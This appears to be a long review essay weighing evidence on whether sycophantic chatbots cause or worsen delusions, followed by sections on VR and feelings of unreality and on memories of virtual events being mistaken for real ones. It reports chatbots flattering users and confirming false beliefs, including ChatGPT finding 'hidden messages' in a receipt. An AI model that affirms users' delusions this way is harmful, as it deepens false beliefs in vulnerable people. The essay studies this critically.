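Chandra and colleagues call their ideal reasoner an upper bound on how well people could resist a sycophantic chatbot. That is doubtful for the modeled user who doesn't know about sycophancy, because she reasons perfectly from the false premise that the chatbot is impartial and gives every message full weight for 100 rounds. A real person might get bored, skim, or never take the chatbot seriously, and would then be harder to mislead.

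The simulated user also has no other source of information. If the user saw impartial headlines of the same quality, it would take five of them on average to undo one invented confirmation, because four in ten point the wrong way. But evidence in ordinary life is often much stronger than a headline. For example, the inventor can build the battery and measure it. The theory is most plausible for beliefs that are hard to check, such as having a cosmic mission, and for people who have stopped talking to anyone but the chatbot.

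The simulated rates also don't estimate how often any of this happens. The researchers chose their settings arbitrarily, within a range that seemed plausible, and say that other choices change the overall rates but not the pattern. They take a sycophancy rate of 50–70% for real chatbots from tests by Fanous and colleagues. Batista and Griffiths cite a less alarming figure from the same work, that models dropped a correct answer for a wrong one in 14.7% of cases after the user disagreed. A model of this kind can show that a spiral doesn't require illness or bad reasoning, but not that these were absent from the spirals people have reported. It also equates delusion with 99% confidence, and its simulated user would change her mind if given good contrary evidence, unlike a person with a clinical delusion.

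The user's starting belief may matter most. The simulated user begins undecided between two claims, but hardly anyone begins undecided about whether they can fly. With the same evidence, a belief that starts at one in a million needs 46 more confirmations than contradictions to reach 99%. Someone that sceptical would almost never state the belief as her opinion, so a sycophantic bot would mostly confirm the opposite. Something has to make the idea seem plausible first, which could be a game, a run of sleepless nights, an illness, or a suggestion from the chatbot itself. The model leaves out chatbot suggestions because its bot only responds to opinions the user already holds.

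## The view that the danger is small or limited to vulnerable people

Some psychiatrists think chatbots worsen psychosis in people who are already ill or becoming ill, but seldom cause it in anyone else. A sycophantic chatbot can do little to reinforce an odd idea until the user finds it plausible, and these psychiatrists think illness usually makes it seem plausible. Other sceptics think the alarm is overstated, because delusions have long featured the technology of their day and any product with a billion users will have some who are psychotic.

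Both positions play down the risk to healthy people, but they lead to different advice. A psychiatrist who believes chatbots worsen psychosis will ask a patient with schizophrenia how much time they spend on ChatGPT, while one who thinks the danger is overstated has no more reason to ask about ChatGPT than about television.

### Making an illness worse

In March 2026 *The Lancet Psychiatry* published a review of "AI-associated delusions" by a team led by Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) describes the review as a synthesis of 20 cases reported in the media. Some users believed they were having a spiritual awakening, some believed the AI was sentient, and some had become romantically attached to it. The review proposes a typical course in which a person starts using a chatbot, drifts away from what other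 people accept as real, and eventually acts on the new beliefs. Rachel Sim's news report on the review adds that chatbots can also offer people with mental illness companionship and therapeutic dialogue.

*Delusions by design?* (Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026), a conference abstract from the same team based on about 15 cases, concludes that the evidence so far points to chatbots reinforcing delusional beliefs, not causing schizophrenia in people who did not have it. It adds that nobody knows how common such cases are or what happens to the people in the long run. Press reports are also a poor basis for deciding who was ill beforehand because, as Augustin and colleagues point out, most reported cases include no structured psychiatric assessment. It is often unclear whether a person had a new psychosis, an older, undiagnosed one, or something milder than a clinical delusion.

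Some clinicians have reached the same conclusion from their own patients. Slow Boring's *Chatbots may not be causing psychosis, but they’re probably making it worse* describes 12 people whom the psychiatrist Keith Sakata saw in hospital with severe psychotic symptoms after obsessive chatbot use. Many already had risk factors, including mental illness, drug use, pregnancy and infection. Sakata thinks AI accelerated their psychosis and made it more severe, but did not cause it.

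Chatbots may affect these patients most because people with psychosis tend to reach firm conclusions on little evidence and to see intentions where there are none. A chatbot supplies apparent evidence for as long as the user keeps typing, and it writes as though it were a person. Augustin and colleagues suggest that these two biases make it easier for the user and chatbot to build a delusion together.

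A reader survey gives a rough idea of the mix. In Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis* (2025), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander asked readers whether anyone close to them had shown signs of AI psychosis, and he classified 60 of the cases they described:

| What the respondent reported | Cases |
|---|---|
| A psychotic illness before the chatbot use | 19 |
| No earlier psychosis, but a major risk factor such as certain drugs or an obsession with conspiracy theories | 19 |
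| No known risk factor, and odd new beliefs in an otherwise mostly normal person | 16 |
| No known risk factor, and apparent clinical psychosis | 6 |

Only a tenth of the cases fit the most frightening pattern, in which a healthy person becomes fully psychotic. The true share may be lower, because a friend may not know about an earlier episode or a psychotic parent. But the 16 people with odd new beliefs make it harder to argue that only the ill are at risk, because their beliefs are roughly what the theory of sycophancy predicts for people of sound mind.

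### Who counts as vulnerable

Some people with no psychiatric history seem to have become ill. The Rainforest Journalism Fund describes Jim, whose life was chaotic but who had never experienced psychosis or mania before he fell ill while talking to the chatbot Grok. Augustin and colleagues treat cases like his separately. They suggest that when the user was previously healthy, the illness is more like coming to believe a conspiracy theory or being drawn into a cult than like schizophrenia.

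*Playing with the dials of belief*, another paper from Morrin's research group, notes that these delusions often appear without the disorganized thinking and other symptoms of a primary psychotic disorder. Chatbots could therefore give some healthy people delusions without changing the number of people with schizophrenia.

"Vulnerable" is also a wider category than it sounds. Besides the pregnancy and infection on Sakata's list, the risk factors that Augustin and colleagues collect from other work include lack of sleep, social isolation and adolescents' search for identity. A danger limited to people with these risk factors would still extend to much of the population. Because the conditions are so common, finding one in someone who has become psychotic is weak evidence that the person would have become psychotic anyway.

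### Old delusions and new machines

One argument that the alarm is overstated is that people had delusions involving new technology long before AI. In 1810 John Haslam published an account of James Tilly Matthews, who believed that an "air loom" was controlling him with magnetically charged gases. A century later, the Viennese psychoanalyst Victor Tausk described a whole class of such machines in *The Origin of the Influencing Machine in Schizophrenia* (1919). His patients spoke of boxes, cranks, wires and batteries but could give only vague hints of how the apparatus worked. If it made them see pictures, it was generally a magic lantern or a film projector. As science became more widely known, patients used more of it to explain the machines.

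More importantly, Tausk claimed that strange sensations came first, and a patient's own thoughts, face or limbs might feel alien. Some patients later blamed an enemy's telepathy, and some finally blamed a machine, to explain what they already felt. If he was right, removing magic lanterns from Vienna would not have cured these patients. However, Tausk pieced the sequence together from people at different stages and never followed one patient through all of it.

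Hospital records show the same borrowing on a larger scale. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* (Bokhari, Osman and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study of Slovenian records from 1881 to 2000, in which delusions of influence and control became more common after radio and television arrived. In an American outpatient programme between 2016 and 2024, 104 of the 201 patients with delusions had delusions about technology, and the odds of having one rose by about 15% a year. Several authors describe patients who had delusions about the internet although they were unfamiliar with it. Living in a society that talked about the internet was enough to give these patients the idea, since they can't have got it from spending too many hours online.

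Psychiatrists use the term pathoplasticity for the way a culture shapes what an illness is about without causing it. Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, apply the idea to chatbots and argue that AI psychosis is a familiar illness in a contemporary form. The historical records are consistent with this view but don't prove it, because they show what delusions were about, not how many people became ill. Delusions about television could make up a growing share of all delusions whether television made more people ill, made fewer people ill, or had no effect on the number.

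Carlbring and Andersson also give the best reply to their own argument: "Books and films do not converse." Augustin and colleagues cite reports of a man who asked ChatGPT to search a receipt for Chinese food for hidden messages. ChatGPT generated a response agreeing that the receipt needed analysis and listing supposed references to his mother, his former girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic symbol. A patient who hears secret messages on the radio has to find them in a programme made for everybody, whereas ChatGPT tailored its response to this man.

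In Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, Morrin calls the result "a sort of echo chamber for one". A conversation with a chatbot can also continue long after a friend would have got bored or gone home. One man with no previous mental illness reportedly spent more than 300 hours talking to one.

This difference weakens the analogy with Tausk's patients, who could include a magic lantern in their explanations but could not get an explanation from it. A chatbot can suggest an explanation before the person has formed one, when they have only an uneasy feeling that something has changed and ask what it might mean. Augustin and colleagues still leave open whether this is a new way for delusions to form or a more intense version of an old one.

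### Earlier alarms about media

According to Gizmodo, the investor David Sacks dismissed AI psychosis on a podcast as a moral panic like the one about social media 20 years ago. The comparison supports his view only if the fears about social media proved unfounded, which is doubtful.

Alexander discusses QAnon, the conspiracy theory that Donald Trump is secretly fighting a ring of child abusers among liberal elites. It spread through social media, but psychiatrists did not start diagnosing "social media psychosis", partly because they don't usually count a widely shared belief as a delusion. By that convention, a thousand people might count as psychotic if each got a different false belief from a chatbot, but not if they all got the same one from Facebook. A false belief could therefore spread to many people, through social media or chatbots, without doctors recording any new illness. This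 is a reason not to measure epistemic harm by counting psychiatric cases alone.

### A billion users

In *Stories of AI turning users delusional don't make sense*, Masley (2025) argues that chatbots have so many users that some would have delusions by coincidence. He starts from a billion weekly users and a very rough estimate that 1 person in 444 is especially prone to religious delusions, which means about 2.25 million weekly users would be prone to them regardless of chatbot use. He assumes that 10,000 people believe a chatbot is God, which is less than 0.5% of that group. The headline he was answering was about "tens of thousands", but even 50,000 would be only about 2%. He asks whether anyone would be surprised to learn that thousands of YouTube users think God speaks to them through its recommendations.

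The same reasoning applies to new cases of psychosis. If one person in 4,000 develops psychosis for the first time each year, a billion users would include 250,000 new cases a year, or about 4,800 a week, even if chatbots had no effect. Some of these people will have been talking to a chatbot when they became ill, and their families will find the logs.

This is a good reason to distrust a collection of newspaper stories, but it is not evidence that chatbots are safe. If chatbots raised the rate in this example by a tenth, 25,000 more people would become psychotic every year, which would be a serious harm. Nobody could tell those people from the other 250,000 by reading about individual cases, so the high background rate that makes coincidences likely would also hide a real effect. Coincidence also cannot explain why ChatGPT told a man that his suspicions were correct, even if he only happened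 to be becoming paranoid when he opened it.

Masley also explains why so many stories appeared in April and May 2025. ChatGPT's weekly users roughly doubled around then, so the number of deluded users should have doubled too. But in late April OpenAI also released an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering, then withdrew it within days. Either change would have produced more stories, and the timing alone can't show how much each contributed.

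### When the illness comes first

Another objection is that the illness causes the chatbot use. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* notes that people in the early stages of a first psychosis often ask search engines about their delusional perceptions, and that they can now ask chatbots instead. Mania also increases use, because someone who sleeps an hour a night and believes they have made a profound discovery has more to write and more time to write it. Masley concludes that the trouble starts when a person becomes interested in mysticism or conspiracy theories, often because of a mental health episode, and that without ChatGPT they would have found similar material through Google.

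The objection is valid but limited, because an effect of an illness can also make the illness worse. Alexander compares this to sleep in bipolar disorder. Mania keeps people awake, and lost sleep can bring on mania in those prone to it, so a few late nights spent on a work report can start a cycle that continues after the report is finished. Chatbot use could work the same way. Illness leads someone to use a chatbot, the chatbot agrees with them, and the excitement keeps them awake for another night. Reverse causation therefore counts against the claim that chatbots make healthy people psychotic, but we would expect to see it if chatbots make ill people worse.

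Masley also argues that ChatGPT resists crazy ideas, and that anyone who forces it to agree with one must already be detached from reality. Augustin and colleagues cite work by Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds that suggests otherwise. A chatbot begins in the role of a helpful assistant, but over many exchanges a user can draw it into a very different role "deliberately or unwittingly". A user who does this unwittingly doesn't notice forcing it to agree, because an impartial assistant seems to have slowly come round to their opinion.

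### Virtual things as real things

In *Reality+* (2022), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that virtual objects are real digital objects. A virtual table exists as data in a computer, affects what happens (another user's cup can rest on it), and doesn't vanish when people stop believing in it. An experienced user correctly sees it as a virtual table in a virtual room. A calculator in a virtual world can even do real calculations, although a virtual car is not a genuine car. A person could therefore spend every afternoon in a headset without believing anything false.

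Some philosophers reply that virtual objects are closer to fictions, like the props in a game of make-believe. This dispute matters less to the question of harm than it seems to, because readers of novels aren't deceived either. On both accounts, knowing what sort of thing they are dealing with protects users.

Chalmers's argument doesn't show that users will keep that knowledge. The virtual café may be a real digital café, but a woman who later remembers it as one she visited in Leeds is still wrong. The argument also has no bearing on derealization, which can trouble a person whose beliefs are all true. It offers even less reassurance about chatbots, because the people in these cases were mistaken about whether what ChatGPT told them was true, not about whether ChatGPT exists.

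### What each position predicts

If chatbots worsen psychosis but seldom cause it, the effect of heavy use should depend on the user. Patients should relapse more often and hold their delusions more firmly, while people with no vulnerability who spend just as many hours with chatbots should change little. If sycophancy misleads sound minds, however, false beliefs should become more common among those people too. And if the cues that help people tell real from artificial vanish as media become more realistic, all healthy people should make more errors about what is real.

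Another test is how the rate of first episodes changes over time. If chatbots only bring forward episodes that would have happened anyway, first episodes should occur at younger ages and be more common for a while, then return to their usual rate. If chatbots cause new illness, the rate should stay high as long as people keep using them in the same way.

If the alarm is overstated, chatbots would change what delusions are about without making psychosis more common or severe. More patients would mention ChatGPT each year, as earlier patients mentioned radio. Patients who talk to chatbots all night would do no worse than equally ill patients who spend the night on something else. A less sycophantic model would not help anybody recover, and reports of deluded users would rise and fall with the number of people using chatbots, regardless of how flattering the latest model was.

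## Does virtual reality leave the real world feeling unreal?

Madary and Metzinger predicted that long immersion in virtual reality could make the real world and the user's own body feel unreal. In experiments, headsets seem to produce such feelings in healthy adults, but the feelings are mild and usually gone by the next day. Much less is known about people who use headsets for months or who already have a psychiatric disorder.

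### Half an hour of Skyrim

The best-designed experiment is a randomised trial by Niclas Braun of the University of Bonn and his colleagues, with Carina Peckmann as the paper's first author. They ran it after finding forum posts in which VR gamers described feeling detached from themselves or the world and blamed their headsets. Such posts can't establish the cause, because some headset owners would have had these feelings anyway. *Virtual reality can induce mild and transient symptoms of depersonalization and derealization* (Dolan, 2022), a news report with comments from Braun, describes the trial. Eighty people with no psychiatric or neurological disorder were randomly assigned to play the fantasy game Skyrim for half an hour with either a headset or an ordinary screen. They completed a questionnaire just before playing, just after, a day later and a week later.

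The questionnaire was the "state" version of the Cambridge Depersonalization Scale. It measures how strongly a person has each feeling at that moment, for example whether the surroundings seem to be behind a veil or fog (Kusztor, Mulay and colleagues, 2025, *Lifting the veil*), so it is well suited to finding out how the real world feels once the headset is off.

Scores tended to rise in both groups straight after the game, but they rose more in the headset group. Half an hour of absorbing play, followed by odd questions about whether one's body feels like one's own, can raise scores even without a headset. A simple before-and-after comparison would therefore overstate the headset's effect. Only the headset group's extra rise over the screen group counts as that effect.

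Braun told Dolan that the symptoms were mild, stayed below clinically significant levels and were evident only directly after use. Dolan's report gives the direction of the effects but no averages, so "mild" is the researchers' own description.

A trial of this size could easily miss a rare, lasting reaction. If one user in 50 felt unreal for weeks, a group of 40 headset players would have a 45% chance of including no such user. Braun also notes that his team tested only one game and did not study people at increased risk of psychosis or people with anxiety or post-traumatic stress disorder. The players knew whether they were wearing a headset, so some may have expected to feel strange afterwards.

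### One game played three ways

If headsets cause these feelings, more immersive equipment might cause stronger ones. De Pisapia, Polo and Signorelli (2026) tested this in *Immersive Virtual Reality Gameplay Alters Embodiment, Time Perception, and States of Consciousness* with 72 young adults who had never used VR. All played the same 35-minute part of the game Half-Life: Alyx. One group sat at a screen with a mouse and keyboard, another stood still in a headset and used a joystick to move in the game, and the third wore a headset and walked on a treadmill that allows steps in any direction. Afterwards they all answered 94 questions about altered states of consciousness.

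Both headset groups scored about 0.8 standard deviations higher than the screen group on "positive depersonalization", or pleasant forms of detachment from oneself. At that difference, the average headset player scored higher than roughly 79% of the screen players. The treadmill group also scored higher than the screen group on disembodiment, the feeling of being outside one's body or not having one.

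Derealization is less clear. The headset players seemed to score higher on "positive derealization" as well, but the difference did not survive a correction for the number of tests. The questionnaire has many scales, about 16 judging by the published figures. Testing 16 scales at the usual 5% level would produce nearly one false alarm on average even if the equipment made no difference. De Pisapia and colleagues therefore ranked the results by their p-values. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the equipment had no effect. To pass, the result in place k out of m must satisfy

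p ≤ 0.05 × k/m

or rank above another result that does. Positive derealization came fifth with a p-value of 0.023, and the limit for fifth place out of 16 is about 0.016. No result below it passed either. This leaves an effect on derealization unproven, but it doesn't rule one out, because an experiment with 24 people per group can reliably detect only fairly large differences.

The questionnaire was also retrospective, so players may have been rating how the game felt rather than how the laboratory looked afterwards. In all three groups, players who felt more present in the game scored higher on positive derealization. The correlation was strongest, at 0.75, among those who had only looked at a screen, which would make sense if the scale was partly measuring absorption in the game. The Skyrim trial is better evidence on whether the real world feels unreal afterwards, because its questions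 were about the present moment and it included a measurement from before the game.

De Pisapia's team also looked for effects on thinking. Headset players did about as well as screen players at naming the colours of words and inventing unusual uses for a paperclip. The treadmill group was worse than the screen group at estimating how long they had played. Physical effort could explain the difference, but the researchers didn't measure it.

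### The players who felt sick

The experiment started with 93 people, and most of those it lost had become too sick to finish the game:

| Equipment | Assigned | Left because of sickness | Lost to a technical fault | Analysed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen | 25 | 0 | 1 | 24 |
| Headset | 37 | 11 | 2 | 24 |
| Headset and treadmill | 31 | 5 | 2 | 24 |

Random assignment makes groups similar at the start, but this analysis compares only the people who finished. People who felt sick dropped out of the headset groups, while the screen group still includes people who would have felt sick in a headset. The groups may therefore have differed in more than their equipment.

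An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose the screen group averages 20 points for depersonalization and the 24 people who finished in a headset average 30, an apparent effect of 10 points. If the 11 who left sick would have averaged 40, the average for all 35 headset users would be about 33 and the true effect about 13 points. If they would have averaged 10, the headset average would be about 24 and the true effect about 4 points.

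The experiment may have underestimated the effect. Among the people who finished, those with more sickness had higher total scores for altered consciousness, so the people who left might have scored higher still. But sickness did not predict scores for depersonalization or disembodiment, and both effects remained after the researchers adjusted for it, so the players probably did not simply mistake nausea for detachment. Adjusting for sickness cannot make up for the missing answers of the people who left, and De Pisapia and colleagues accept that their findings apply mainly to people who can tolerate a headset.

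Sickness was more common among players who stood still than among those who walked. This fits the systematic review *Adverse Effects of Virtual and Augmented Reality Interventions in Psychiatry*, which attributes the sickness mainly to a mismatch between the senses. When a player uses a joystick to move, the scene shifts in front of the eyes but the balance organs in the inner ear register no movement.

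### Months of use

Madary and Metzinger worried about heavy use, which a single-session study can't test. Barreda-Ángeles and Hartmann (2023), in *Experiences of Depersonalization/Derealization Among Users of Virtual Reality Applications*, surveyed 754 VR users about their symptoms and the time they spent in VR over the previous six months. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a convenient result later. After adjusting for other factors, they found no linear relationship between hours of use and symptoms. They conclude that ordinary VR use does not cause long-term symptoms in most users.

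Symptoms were more common among younger women and among people who felt more strongly that the virtual body was their own. In further analyses, newer users reported more symptoms, as did those who had longer sessions.

People may get used to headsets, which would explain why newer users have more symptoms. But the survey would show the same pattern if users with symptoms gave up VR. Suppose that 10 of 100 beginners have symptoms and 8 of those 10 quit. The rate among the remaining 92 is then about 2%, down from 10%, though nobody has recovered. Quitting could also hide a real relationship between hours and symptoms. The finding about long sessions is also ambiguous, because long sessions might cause symptoms, or people who feel uneasy in the real world might stay longer in the virtual one. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to follow the same people from their first session,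 including those who stop.

One small experiment did follow people through repeated sessions, but its aim was to help them realise during a dream that they were dreaming. In *Virtual reality training of lucid dreaming*, Gott, Bovy and colleagues (2020) gave thirteen volunteers twelve 45-minute VR sessions over four weeks, using games chosen for being dreamlike. In one game, the volunteer waited tables in a café where clocks began to run backwards and customers turned into mannequins whenever the volunteer looked away.

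Several of these volunteers described mild to moderate feelings of dissociation, a broader term that includes depersonalization and derealization. The feelings typically faded after an hour or two, which is consistent with the Skyrim trial. The training also had the volunteers ask themselves about eight times a day whether they were dreaming, and that alone might make ordinary life feel odd. Another group did the same exercise without headsets, but the researchers did not measure dissociation, so the two groups cannot be compared on it.

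Every session in these experiments lasted less than an hour. Somebody who works in a headset all day might react more strongly than these volunteers, or might adapt, and short sessions provide little evidence about which is more likely.

### Illusions designed to cause detachment

Earlier studies are often cited as evidence that VR causes dissociation, but they were small and had weaker comparisons. According to De Pisapia and colleagues, 2010 work by Aardema and colleagues found that VR temporarily reduced people's sense of being present in the real world, especially if they were already prone to becoming absorbed in things.

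*Out-of-Body Experience in Virtual Reality Induces Acute Dissociation* (van Heugten-van der Kloet, Cosgrave and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment on 25 visitors to a science open day at an Oxford museum. The headset showed participants live video of themselves from a camera about three metres in front of them, not a virtual world. One experimenter touched a point below the camera while another, out of sight, touched the participant's real shoulder. Somebody then threw a ball at the camera and asked the participant to catch it. The experience lasted at most five minutes.

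On a scale from 0 to 4, average dissociation rose from 0.19 to 0.65. The largest increase, from 0.08 to 1.16, was in the feeling that one's body was different, for example unusually large or small. These scores are still near the bottom of the scale, and the illusion was designed to produce this kind of detachment. The experiment had no comparison group, and according to the paper, participants could easily have guessed what they were expected to feel.

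The individual answers also show a problem with the total score. Agreement that things seemed unreal, as in a dream, rose from 0.20 to 0.68, while agreement that things seemed very real, with a special clarity, rose more, from 0.36 to 1.00. The questionnaire counts both as derealization. A person who took off the headset and found the museum wonderfully vivid, as Jaron Lanier's early users found the physical world, would therefore score higher for derealization. Researchers who report only the total can't distinguish that person from someone who found the museum dreamlike.

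### Feeling unreal and judging what is real

Even a long-lasting effect would not necessarily make people worse at recognising what is real. Kusztor and colleagues tested this by studying feelings of unreality (derealization) in general, rather than those caused by VR. They recruited 200 people online and showed them photographs of flowers, rooms, landscapes and people, some with the colour or contrast turned up or down. Participants rated how real each picture looked compared with what they usually see. If derealization makes the world look less colourful, people with stronger symptoms should rate the pictures differently.

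They didn't, or at most they rated all the pictures very slightly lower. When colour varied, the results were over 1,000 times more probable under a statistical model that ignored symptom scores than under one that used them, and when contrast varied, they were over 100 times more probable. In a further experiment, 125 people adjusted pictures to match everyday life. On average, they made the pictures 10–20% more colourful or higher in contrast than the originals, whatever their symptoms.

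Kusztor's team infers that the faded look people describe probably comes from how they interpret their experience, not from a change in what they see. The participants were not patients, although about a fifth scored above a proposed clinical cut-off for long-term symptoms. Someone whose idea of normal had faded along with their experience might also give ordinary ratings. The researchers consider this unlikely but can't rule it out. Still, the result makes it harder to argue that an hour of derealization after a game would make someone mistake the artificial for the real.

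Psychosis is different, because people can lose the knowledge that a strange experience is false. In *UnReal?*, Drori, Bar-Tal and colleagues (2020) used VR to study how people notice that something is wrong with the world. They built a virtual flat and altered it by tilting it, stretching it, making it grainy or raising the wearer's viewpoint. Fifteen people saw the normal and altered flats for two seconds each and said whether they were the same. The software adjusted the alterations to find the smallest one that each person could detect.

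People who were worse at noticing a raised viewpoint also reported more psychosis-like experiences, such as suspicion or disrupted perception, with a correlation of 0.61. But six alterations and two questionnaires allow at least 12 comparisons. If these were independent, chance would produce at least one correlation this strong about 17% of the time. Drori and colleagues had expected the link to be clearest for alterations to the wearer's own viewpoint, which makes it somewhat more credible. Even so, the correlation comes from 15 healthy people who reported few such experiences.

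Another 15 people rated how real the flat felt on a scale from 0 to 100. The unaltered flat averaged 77, and the largest increase in height reduced the rating to about 10. A few people gave even the unaltered flat extremely low ratings, apparently because they refused to treat a virtual room as real. The experiments did not test whether time in the flat changed anyone's sense of reality outside it, and they included no patients.

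### Virtual reality as a treatment for psychosis

Clinicians already use VR headsets to treat people with psychosis, though this may seem reckless. In ordinary therapy, a patient might test a fear by going somewhere frightening and seeing what happens. VR can provide a controlled version of that exercise.

*Anticipation and prevention of real risks of virtual environments in psychiatry* notes that some patients have trouble telling the real world from the virtual one because of their condition, and that patients worry about losing that ability. A patient who is already confused may also not fully understand what they are consenting to.

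The systematic review of adverse effects lists worsening symptoms, addiction and delusions about VR as possible harms, although a delusion about a headset may only replace an older one about another device. It also acknowledges that VR treatment can cause depersonalization and derealization. According to the review, better equipment and shorter sessions are making unpleasant effects rarer and milder, but some people will still have them.

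Small trials cannot establish that VR is safe. *Akzeptanz und Nebenwirkungen einer Virtuellen-Realitäts-Intervention bei Menschen mit Psychose und gesunden Kontrollprobanden* is a German study of acceptance and side effects in which 39 patients with psychosis and 20 healthy people used VR at two appointments. The researchers measured psychotic symptoms before and after, which is the right comparison. But even if none of 39 patients has a serious reaction, the true rate could still be as high as about 7%. A patient at an appointment also has a clinician nearby to notice confusion and stop the session, while a patient using a headset alone does not.

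### What a mild reaction means

Brief feelings of unreality are common even without VR. Van Heugten-van der Kloet and colleagues cite research in which 80–90% of people reported having had at least mild dissociative experiences at some point. Feeling slightly detached for an hour after a game is within that ordinary range, although it could matter to someone driving home. A clinician would be more concerned about feelings that persisted, caused distress or interfered with daily life.

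Some psychiatrists think VR may also cause lasting illness. *Body-technology interfaces* (Ricci, Martinotti and Chiappini, 2026) proposes eight conditions linked to wearable devices, VR and similar technology, including a "virtual depersonalization disorder". It presents them as hypotheses or as variants of known conditions, and says the evidence is mainly theory, case reports and observations of how people use the technology. The Skyrim trial doesn't support a new diagnosis, because its participants' symptoms did not last until the next day.

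Every study of dissociation described here relies on what people say they feel, so better measurement would help. Gatus, Jamieson and Stevenson (2022), in *Past and Future Explanations for Depersonalization and Derealization Disorder*, suggest recording the brain's small electrical response to each heartbeat. They theorize that depersonalization and derealization involve a fault in how the brain predicts signals from inside the body. If they are right, the recordings could reveal a change even in someone who did not know what the experimenters expected.

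The experiments on VR and dissociation have mostly tested healthy adults, many of them in their early twenties. We can learn little from them about children, or about people with persistent derealization, which a headset might worsen. The experiments also used carefully built games or live video. In an AI-generated world such as Genie 4's, details can drift as the user moves around, much as the café changed whenever Gott's volunteers looked away. We don't yet know whether hours in such a world would leave the real one feeling stranger than Skyrim does.

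## Are events in virtual reality later remembered as real?

Feelings of unreality after a headset session usually fade within a day, but the memory of the session can last for years. Someone who knew a scene was virtual while looking at it could still remember it later as real. Healthy adults make this mistake in experiments, though they also make the opposite one and remember real things as virtual.

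### The basic test

In 2001 Hunter Hoffman and colleagues, building on an experiment from 1995, described a test in which people see some objects in reality and others in a headset, and later say which were which. They called it a "sort of Turing test of how convincing the virtual world is". In Turing's original test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by reading their written answers, whereas participants in this test judge from their own memory.

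*Using Visual Cues to Prevent Memory Confusion* (Petiot, Sauzéon and Dragicevic, 2025) reviews four experiments that compared real objects with objects in virtual reality. Participants were wrong about whether 17% to 27% of the objects had been real or virtual. Guessing would have made them wrong half the time.

### Thirty toy animals

One of the four is *The human source memory system struggles to distinguish virtual reality and reality*, by Rubo, Messerli and Munsch (2021). They used photographs to make computer models of 30 lifelike toy animals. Participants saw each animal for five seconds, either as the toy itself on a laboratory table, as a computer model in a headset, or as the same model on a monitor. The virtual room and table resembled the real ones.

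Participants did six rounds, each using two of the three settings, with 15 animals per setting. Right after each round, they looked at pictures of all 30 animals, said where they had just seen each one and rated how sure they were. They knew that their memory was being tested.

| Settings in the round | Wrong answers | Mistakes per 30 animals | Sources unknown, if every mistake was a guess |
|---|---|---|---|
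| Headset and monitor | 25.6% | 7.7 | 51% |
| Headset and reality | 16.6% | 5.0 | 33% |
| Monitor and reality | 10.8% | 3.2 | 22% |

The last column doubles the error rate because someone guessing between two settings is right half the time. People confused reality with the headset more often than with the monitor, but by only about two animals in 30.

Participants mixed up the headset with the monitor far more often than with reality (top row), which limits what the paper's title suggests. Both displays showed the same computer models, so people apparently remembered something that marked an animal as computer-made, even when they couldn't remember which display it was on. The two displays may still leave different memory traces. *Engrams Formed in Virtual Reality Exhibit Reduced Familiarity Upon Retrieval* (2025) reports that the brain's electrical activity differed between headset and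 PC memories while people identified their source, but that comparison included no memories of real objects.

Participants who were surer of their answers on average made fewer mistakes. But among the confident answers, mistakes were most common for animals seen in the headset. People sometimes remembered a virtual animal as having been in the real room and felt certain about it, which left them no reason to check. These confident mistakes also suggest that the figures in the last column are too high, since not every mistake was a guess.

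Rubo and colleagues found that participants mistook virtual animals for real ones about as often as the reverse. They remembered 17.5% of the animals seen in the headset as real and 15.8% of the real toy animals as virtual. Letting participants handle the animals made no detectable difference, although they could feel only the real ones.

The pandemic ended the experiment early, after 19 participants aged between 20 and 30. With so few, the true average rate of confusing the headset with reality could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 22%. The high rate of confusion between headset and monitor is fairly certain, but the difference that gave the paper its title is less so (p = 0.03), and a larger experiment might find it much smaller.

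The same 30 animals also appeared in every round. By the sixth round, a participant might correctly remember seeing an animal in the headset, but from two rounds earlier. That answer would count as a mistake even though the participant had not confused the virtual with the real.

The experiment therefore shows that source confusion happens, but not how often headset owners experience it. Rubo and colleagues imagine an architect who spends more and more time in virtual building sites and loses track of which sites they have physically visited. The experiment tested memory only minutes after people saw toy animals, so it can't show how likely that is. Rubo and colleagues also see a possible benefit, because a patient who gets used to heights on a virtual tower may be calmer on a real one partly because the patient remembers the two in similar ways.

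### What gives the virtual away

Bonnail, Frommel and colleagues (2024), in *Was it Real or Virtual?*, tested 29 people and confirmed that source confusion occurs with recent headsets. To decide whether a memory came from virtual reality or real life, participants used the features of the memory and their assumptions about what virtual reality can do, as the source monitoring framework would predict. For example, many people expect virtual objects to be poorly rendered, so a crude-looking object seems virtual and a finely detailed one seems real.

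A man who last tried a headset in 2016 might therefore mistake a sharp memory from this year's model for a memory of a real event. Bonnail and colleagues warn that as VR becomes more realistic, users could become more prone to such errors. However, a stronger sense of presence doesn't seem to increase them, according to Cheymol and Lopes's (2025) summary of this experiment in *VR Side-Effects*.

Petiot and colleagues knew of no experiment that had deliberately varied how different the virtual and real objects looked. The closest substitute comes from augmented reality, which adds virtual objects to a view of the real world. In *Remembering the physical as virtual*, Fernandes, Wang and Simons (2015) showed people either a 3D-printed shape or a virtual version of one on a monitor with a camera behind it. Because both appeared on the same screen, display quality could not reveal which was which.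 Participants misidentified the objects more than 40% of the time, which is close to guessing. When they could handle the objects, the error rate fell to 27%.

This supports the argument that people lose track of where their memories came from when the usual cues disappear. But the shapes were unfamiliar and had no story attached to them, whereas a real visit to a café includes the walk there, the smell of coffee and the bill. Any of these could help somebody remember years later that they really went.

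People also seem more likely to mistake real objects for virtual ones than the reverse. This happened in three of the five experiments that Petiot and colleagues reviewed, and Hoffman's team named it the "it-had-to-be-virtual effect". The proposed explanation is that people expect virtual things to leave weaker memories, so they assume that anything they remember dimly was virtual. This bias would lead ordinary headset owners to remember fewer virtual events as real, but also to dismiss some real events as virtual.

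Kim, Bullock and colleagues (2025), in *On the Go with AR*, found an extreme form of the bias. They had 24 people wearing augmented reality headsets walk through a hallway and search for glowing gems among real and virtual objects. In a surprise test afterwards, participants remembered some physical objects as virtual but no virtual objects as physical. However, the test included only three virtual objects, and better equipment might not give the same result because this headset's images were easy to tell from real things.

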